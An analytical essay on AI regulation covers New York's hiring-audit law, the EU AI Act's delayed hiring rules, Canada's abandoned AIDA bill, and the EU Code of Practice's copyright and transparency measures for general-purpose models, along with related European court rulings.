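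New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, offers some early evidence on disclosure. The audit reports a ratio much like the disparate-impact ratio that Besse and Castets-Renard discussed in 2018, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. The result suggests that a duty to disclose achieves little if companies can decide that it does not apply to them.

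### The postponement

Europe will have to wait for comparable evidence. The Act's requirements for hiring tools were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* still described the set as incomplete in January 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, arguing that companies needed the standards and other guidance to comply. Its proposal tied the start of the rules to the availability of this support, with a final deadline. The law adopted in July 2026 set fixed dates instead, and the rules for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027.

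The first recital of the amending regulation by the European Union (2026) repeats that the Act should ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. But the delay leaves job applicants without the checks for another 16 months. Some may wait longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 may never have to assess that version.

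The delay gives companies more time, but it weakens Castets-Renard's argument that rules applied before sale provide legal certainty, because companies that prepared for August 2026 had to change their plans. The delay also shows how much the EU model depends on standards bodies, whose late work helped postpone duties that the legislature had already adopted.

### Why Canada's bill was weaker

Canada proposed a shorter version of the same model. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Two parts dealt with privacy, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would have required companies to assess the risks of "high-impact" systems, take measures to reduce them and monitor whether those measures worked. But it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and Castets-Renard called the original text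 "a bit empty".

Under criticism, the minister proposed amendments to his own bill. They listed seven classes of high-impact system:

- employment and recruitment;
- decisions about access to services;
- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour;
- content moderation;
- health care, which she understood to mean the triage of patients;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
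- law enforcement.

She thought the list closely resembled the European one, apart from content moderation, which the EU regulates through its Digital Services Act.

Her strongest criticism was that AIDA banned no uses of AI. The Commission had proposed four bans in 2021, and negotiators had raised the number to eight by the time she spoke. She regretted Canada's omission because it left people less protected and missed a chance to say which uses Canadian society would not accept, whatever safeguards a company offered.

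AIDA relied on criminal penalties, which Castets-Renard admitted could look excessive. She attributed them to Canada's constitution, which gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law and over international and interprovincial trade, while the provinces regulate much of private law. Her Ottawa colleague Jennifer Quaid made a similar point to the House of Commons industry committee, according to openparliament.ca. Quaid warned that unless the two levels of government cooperated, companies could spend years challenging the law in court, as they had with environmental law 25 years earlier.

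Castets-Renard also thought the planned AI and data commissioner was too weak. The amendments gave the commissioner powers similar to those of the privacy commissioner, but the federal budget included only 5 million Canadian dollars for 2024–25.

According to the University of Ottawa, she appeared at the same hearing as Quaid, on 5 December 2023, to comment on the bill. Her exchange there about police use of facial recognition points to another limit of AIDA, which did not apply to federal government institutions. It would have covered a company that sold the software but not the federal police who used it.

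Some observers saw the bill as a sign of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's ability to regulate the global market on its own. Castets-Renard was sceptical and called the phrase a catch-all that now meant little more than that the EU legislates first. Canada had borrowed some ideas, but its bill was much shorter than the 250-page AI Act. The bill also had to fit a different constitution and stay close to the United States, where President Biden's executive order put more weight on security.

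Her argument is stronger against the claim that Canada was copying European law than against Bradford's claim about markets, because a Toronto company that sells hiring software in France must follow the AI Act whatever Canada's Parliament does. If the company finds one version cheaper to maintain than two, Canadian applicants may get the European safeguards as well.

### How the bill failed

Castets-Renard wanted Parliament to improve the bill and pass it, mainly because of the risk of algorithmic discrimination. Civil-society groups and other academics wanted it to start again, objecting that the government had drafted AIDA without proper public consultation and had left the most important questions to later regulations. Some asked the government to withdraw the AI part of the bill. Castets-Renard acknowledged the complaint about consultation, but thought everyone had had time to study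 the text since June 2022.

Businesses feared that the bill would cost too much. Large technology companies told the committee in early 2024 that the high-impact classes were too broad and could cover low-risk tools. On this view, a start-up with a scheduling tool for recruiters might face the same paperwork as a company whose software rejects applicants. The minister's amendments partly addressed the complaint that the bill was vague, but they also made the burden on businesses more concrete.

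The committee had not finished its work when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the bill. The next government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister, and in June 2025 he said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

Provincial rules fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff have had to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Quebec requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions and give the reasons on request. These rules help applicants ask questions, but they do not require developers to test the software before selling it, which was the part of AIDA that mattered most to Castets-Renard.

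### General-purpose models and a law sorted by use

The EU and Canada had both drafted laws that ranked AI systems by use, and had to change their plans when general-purpose models became popular.

EU legislators had begun to discuss the problem before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that would have let the Commission decide how to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", a similar category. Its proposal would also have required developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training. Article 53 contains a broader version of this requirement.

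France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish information about each model and face no penalties at first. The three governments also did not want to hold back European developers, which were competing with much larger American companies.

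Their argument has some force, since the same model can be used to write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use calls for strict checks. But the company that builds the hiring tool may be unable to carry out those checks alone. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes the Act's safeguards as requirements that companies must build in during design and development. If the tool runs on another company's language model, much of that design happened before the tool's maker was involved.

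The final deal of December 2023 combined the two approaches. It put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and left much of the detail to a code of practice. It added stricter duties for models with systemic risk, which it presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Jérémie Harris of the company Gladstone AI had recommended computing power as a measure at the Canadian hearing that same week, openparliament.ca reports. He estimated that training GPT-4 had cost between $40 million and $150 million in computing alone, and argued that anyone who could pay that could also afford an audit. He conceded that the measure was imperfect, partly because developers can improve a model's results after training.

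Castets-Renard discussed these models only briefly in her 2024 talk. She noted that Champagne's amendments had brought them into AIDA, as the EU had done in its own law, and said that the law must take account of models that are not defined by a particular use. She saw their ability to perform cognitive tasks, such as the work of lawyers, as the real break with earlier technology. She also said that the choice of training data raises copyright and privacy questions, but did not propose specific duties for developers.

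The EU's rules for general-purpose models provide only part of the ex ante accountability Castets-Renard wanted. A provider must have its documentation and copyright policy ready when it releases a model, but the model needs no conformity assessment or CE mark. The AI Office can examine the model after release.

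## The Code of Practice: what it asks on copyright and transparency, and who objects

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but leaves the details to the Code of Practice. Two law professors wrote the Code's copyright chapter and are listed on its cover: Alexander Peukert of Goethe University Frankfurt, who co-chaired the working group, and Castets-Renard, its vice-chair for copyright. The same working group produced the transparency chapter, but Castets-Renard is not one of its authors. Its cover lists two computer scientists, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani.

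### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office chose 13 unpaid independent experts to draft the Code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and took comments after each one. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

Model developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They met the chairs in special workshops, while authors' groups, publishers and campaigners mostly had to rely on large online meetings where few people could speak. Developers had this access because only they can sign the Code, and a text that they all refused would have had no effect. The chairs did not need consensus and kept some rules that many participants opposed. But by July 2025 the text already reflected what the main developers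 and the Commission were willing to accept.

The chairs also agreed not to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which clauses Castets-Renard proposed or opposed. Participants have reported some of the drafters' reasons, but usually attribute them to "the Chair".

Her own statements on the subject are brief. In her April 2024 talk, she said only that the choice of training data raises copyright questions. In an introductory note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) explain that they simplified the text and moved some of its performance indicators into the main commitments. They add that the Code does not affect licensing deals between developers and rightsholders. They do not discuss in the note whether companies should be free to train on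 works whose owners have not opted out.

### The transparency chapter

The transparency chapter centres on a Model Documentation Form, which a company fills in for each model and keeps up to date. Some of the answers are for downstream developers, so the maker of a hiring tool, for example, can learn what kinds of input the model accepts, what type of data it was trained on and which uses the company permits. The AI Office and national authorities can request more, such as how the company selected its training data.

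Signatories promise to answer downstream developers' requests for more information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, and to keep old versions of the form for ten years.

The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary of training content separately from the Code. Every provider must use it, including those that did not sign the Code.

### The copyright chapter

The final chapter has five measures. The table compares them with the third draft, which also had a measure on datasets obtained from others.

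| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy (1.1) | One internal document; publishing a summary is optional | The same |
| Lawful access (1.2) | Do not bypass paywalls; make reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites | Do not bypass paywalls; exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
| Opt-outs (1.3) | Obey robots.txt; make best efforts to obey other suitable protocols | Obey robots.txt and other protocols that meet certain conditions |
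| Datasets from others | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Outputs (1.4) | Make reasonable efforts against memorisation that repeatedly leads to infringing outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs |
| Complaints (1.5) | Name a contact point and accept complaints | Also handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time |

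A company can follow all five measures and still infringe copyright. Peukert and Castets-Renard state in the final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and that compliance remains a matter for the courts. Signatories must also check that their policy fits the national law of each member state where they copy works.

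The drafters had trouble with lawful access, a condition of the text and data mining exception. The second draft asked for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. According to Culture Action Europe's *The copyright trap*, rightsholders objected that this reduced a legal requirement to an effort, and they wanted companies to document their access. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, had the opposite worry. It argued in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the wording could create a definition of lawful access that conflicted with EU copyright law.

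The final text avoids the argument by listing two things that crawlers may not do. This makes compliance easier to check, but Measure 1.2 does not stop a crawler from collecting a novel from a pirate site that no European court or authority has yet identified.

Removing the measure on third-party datasets leaves a larger gap. Many developers train on collections that somebody else crawled, and the third draft would have required signatories to try to find out whether the collector had obeyed robots.txt. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chair said that every category of stakeholder had criticised this measure. The final text still covers crawling by a contractor on a signatory's behalf. For datasets that a company downloads, it states only that copyright law still applies.

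### Two news sites

Two imaginary news sites show how the opt-out measure works. Both let anyone read their articles for free, but neither wants AI companies to train on them.

The first site's publisher puts a robots.txt file at the root of its web address, barring the training crawlers it knows about from every page. A signatory's crawler must read the file first and then leave without collecting anything. If it takes the articles anyway, the company has broken its commitment under Measure 1.3, and the publisher can complain to the company's contact point. The publisher may also have a copyright claim in a national court, because it reserved its rights in machine-readable form.

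The second site has no such instruction, only a sentence in its terms of use that forbids text and data mining. The signatory's crawler checks for robots.txt, finds no restriction and copies the articles. This probably complies with the Code, since a sentence in English or French is not a technical protocol. But Measure 1.3 preserves the publisher's right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", so the copying could still infringe copyright.

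German courts have differed on whether an opt-out written in ordinary language counts as "machine-readable". The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. The picture agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs. According to SAA, which represents European audiovisual authors' societies, LAION replied that the opt-out was not machine-readable.

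In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim because LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. But the court suggested that a reservation of rights written in natural language could be valid, since AI companies build software that understands such language. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls this a relatively broad reading in *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025). In December 2025 the appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION and found no proof that the technology available in 2021, when LAION copied the picture, could have processed the terms.

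The second site's position is therefore uncertain today. A current language model can easily recognize a sentence banning text and data mining, so a court could treat a crawl in 2026 differently from one in 2021. Until a higher court settles the question, the publisher would be wise to add a robots.txt file.

### Which opt-outs should count

Rightsholders and COMMUNIA both objected that robots.txt is too blunt. Its designers meant it to manage crawler visits, and it does not distinguish between the ways a company might use a page afterwards. It also works only for people who control a website, so a musician whose songs are on a streaming platform cannot use it.

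According to COMMUNIA, the chairs replied that the Code could require full compliance only with opt-outs based on an international standard, and that robots.txt was the only such standard available. COMMUNIA found this unconvincing because the Copyright Directive requires machine-readable means and doesn't mention standards. COMMUNIA's reading of the directive is better, but the chairs' reply is stronger on practical grounds, because a crawler cannot follow a signal whose format nobody has defined.

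The final text partly met the critics' objections. Signatories must now also follow other protocols that either have been adopted by a standards organisation or are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. COMMUNIA welcomed the change, but how useful it is depends largely on whether those discussions succeed.

The Commission consulted on opt-out protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, as CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports, and planned workshops to agree on a list. *Copyright & AI* (de Champris, 2026), published by a technology industry project, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop, in June 2026, and that the Commission delayed the second. De Champris complains that the Commission excluded the industry's trade associations,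 and argues that none of the seven solutions under discussion is fit for purpose.

The dispute is partly about where to put the signal. Many rightsholders want it in the metadata of a picture or song file, and want companies to preserve it when processing the file. This would help artists who do not control where their work appears. De Champris answers that metadata is easy to alter, that websites routinely strip it, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. De Champris would rather improve robots.txt through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardised it.

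Both sides have a point, so some now favour a register. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a study, then close to completion, of a register based on digital fingerprints. Software would calculate a fingerprint from the content of a work, so a developer could recognise a registered photograph even on someone else's website and without its metadata. Creative Commons, which publishes widely used open licences, also proposes an EU register in its *Key Issues* (2026), and complains that companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. With a register, artists would still have to opt out themselves, and developers would have to compare billions of files with it.

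A publisher that uses robots.txt to refuse AI training may also fear losing its place in search results if the same company runs both a search engine and an AI model. The Code only encourages such companies to prevent this, and technology associations opposed even that, saying it adds to the Act.

While other critics say the Code protects rightsholders too little, the Brussels economics institute Bruegel argued in *A planned code of practice* (2025) that the third draft restricted access to training material unnecessarily. Bruegel accepted that models should not directly reproduce protected works, but it attributed the problem to EU copyright policy itself, which the Code's drafters had no power to change.

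### When a model repeats what it learned

The drafters changed the measure on outputs in every version. They first proposed duties that extended to products built on a model. Developers and civil-society groups objected, and COMMUNIA feared that companies would have to install filters that also blocked lawful uses such as parody and quotation.

The second draft addressed "overfitting", in which a model learns particular examples so closely that it may repeat them. It asked developers to prevent outputs identical or recognisably similar to protected works. Developers called the term too vague and said a model needs some overfitting to perform well. According to Culture Action Europe, the Chair acknowledged that a similar output does not automatically infringe copyright.

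The third draft therefore targeted memorisation, but the drafters dropped that word too. According to COMMUNIA, the Chair explained that memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. The final measure requires safeguards against outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner", which leaves the difficult question of whether an output infringes to copyright law.

Four months later, in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on memorisation in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were stored in the model and that this storage was itself an unlawful copy. It accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but held that it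 does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model. OpenAI could still appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held under British law that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

If higher courts follow the Munich ruling, complying with Measure 1.4 will protect companies less than they may expect. A developer could satisfy the measure by blocking its chatbot from printing song lyrics, but the model itself could still infringe copyright.

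The EU Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles. He adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical questions are provisional.

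He is stricter about answers that draw on articles the chatbot has just fetched from the web. Anyone may use the facts in a news story. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an answer may infringe the publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. Bypassing a paywall to fetch the article may also infringe those rights. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against such use.

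The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled. If the judges agree with it, developers will face less legal risk when training on articles than when summarising them on demand. The Code offers publishers little help with the summaries, because Measure 1.3 concerns crawling for data mining and training. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition lawyer Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google. He says no competition authority has found that they can. A right to refuse is less useful to publishers who are too weak commercially to exercise it.

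### How much companies must disclose

An opt-out also does little if nobody can check whether a company obeyed it. Supporters of a bill in the French Sénat argue that opt-outs have very limited practical effect because companies do not reveal what material they used, and that some AI providers ignore opt-outs.

The first two drafts of the Code would have required companies to publish information about their copyright policies. From the third draft on, the Code only encouraged them to publish a summary. COMMUNIA calls this a missed opportunity and says that the final text abandoned all commitments to public disclosure. That last claim goes too far, because Measure 1.3 still commits signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and to let rightsholders receive automatic updates. The third draft had mentioned publishing this information only as an example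 of what a company could do.

A publisher can use this information to decide which crawlers to block in future, but it needs the public summary of training content to find out whether a company has already copied its articles. COMMUNIA reports that authors' groups and campaigners wanted a complete list of the websites used, while developers opposed naming any. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's template requires companies to list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, with a shorter list for small firms. A large company that collected text from a million domains would have to name 100,000. A national newspaper would probably be on the list, but a local paper or an illustrator's website might not.

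The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used material from a particular domain, but this is voluntary. Rightsholders asked how a company could prove that it complied without full records of its training data. According to Culture Action Europe, the Chair admitted that strict record-keeping would be difficult and preferred to prevent unlawful use at the start. This approach does not help rightsholders who suspect that their work was used unlawfully anyway.

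Castets-Renard predicted in 2019 that intellectual property would limit what companies disclose about their algorithms. Here both sides have intellectual property claims, since authors need the information to enforce their copyright and developers want to keep it as a trade secret.

### Who signed, and what has happened since

By April 2026, 28 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

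Meta's objection is hard to sustain against the copyright chapter as a whole, because the Act itself requires a copyright policy and respect for opt-outs, and several of the chapter's measures repeat conditions already in copyright law. The objection is stronger against the contact point, the complaints procedure and the safeguards on outputs, which Article 53 does not mention.

The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, also runs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Rightsholders cannot obtain damages through the AI Office, so a photographer who wants money for past copying must still go to court or negotiate a licence.

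The rules may change before the courts finish interpreting them. In March 2026 the European Parliament said existing EU law was inadequate for dealing with copyright and generative AI, and asked for more transparency and fair payment. The European Commission replied that it was reviewing the Copyright Directive, including the text and data mining exceptions, and would consider new measures on licensing and enforcement.
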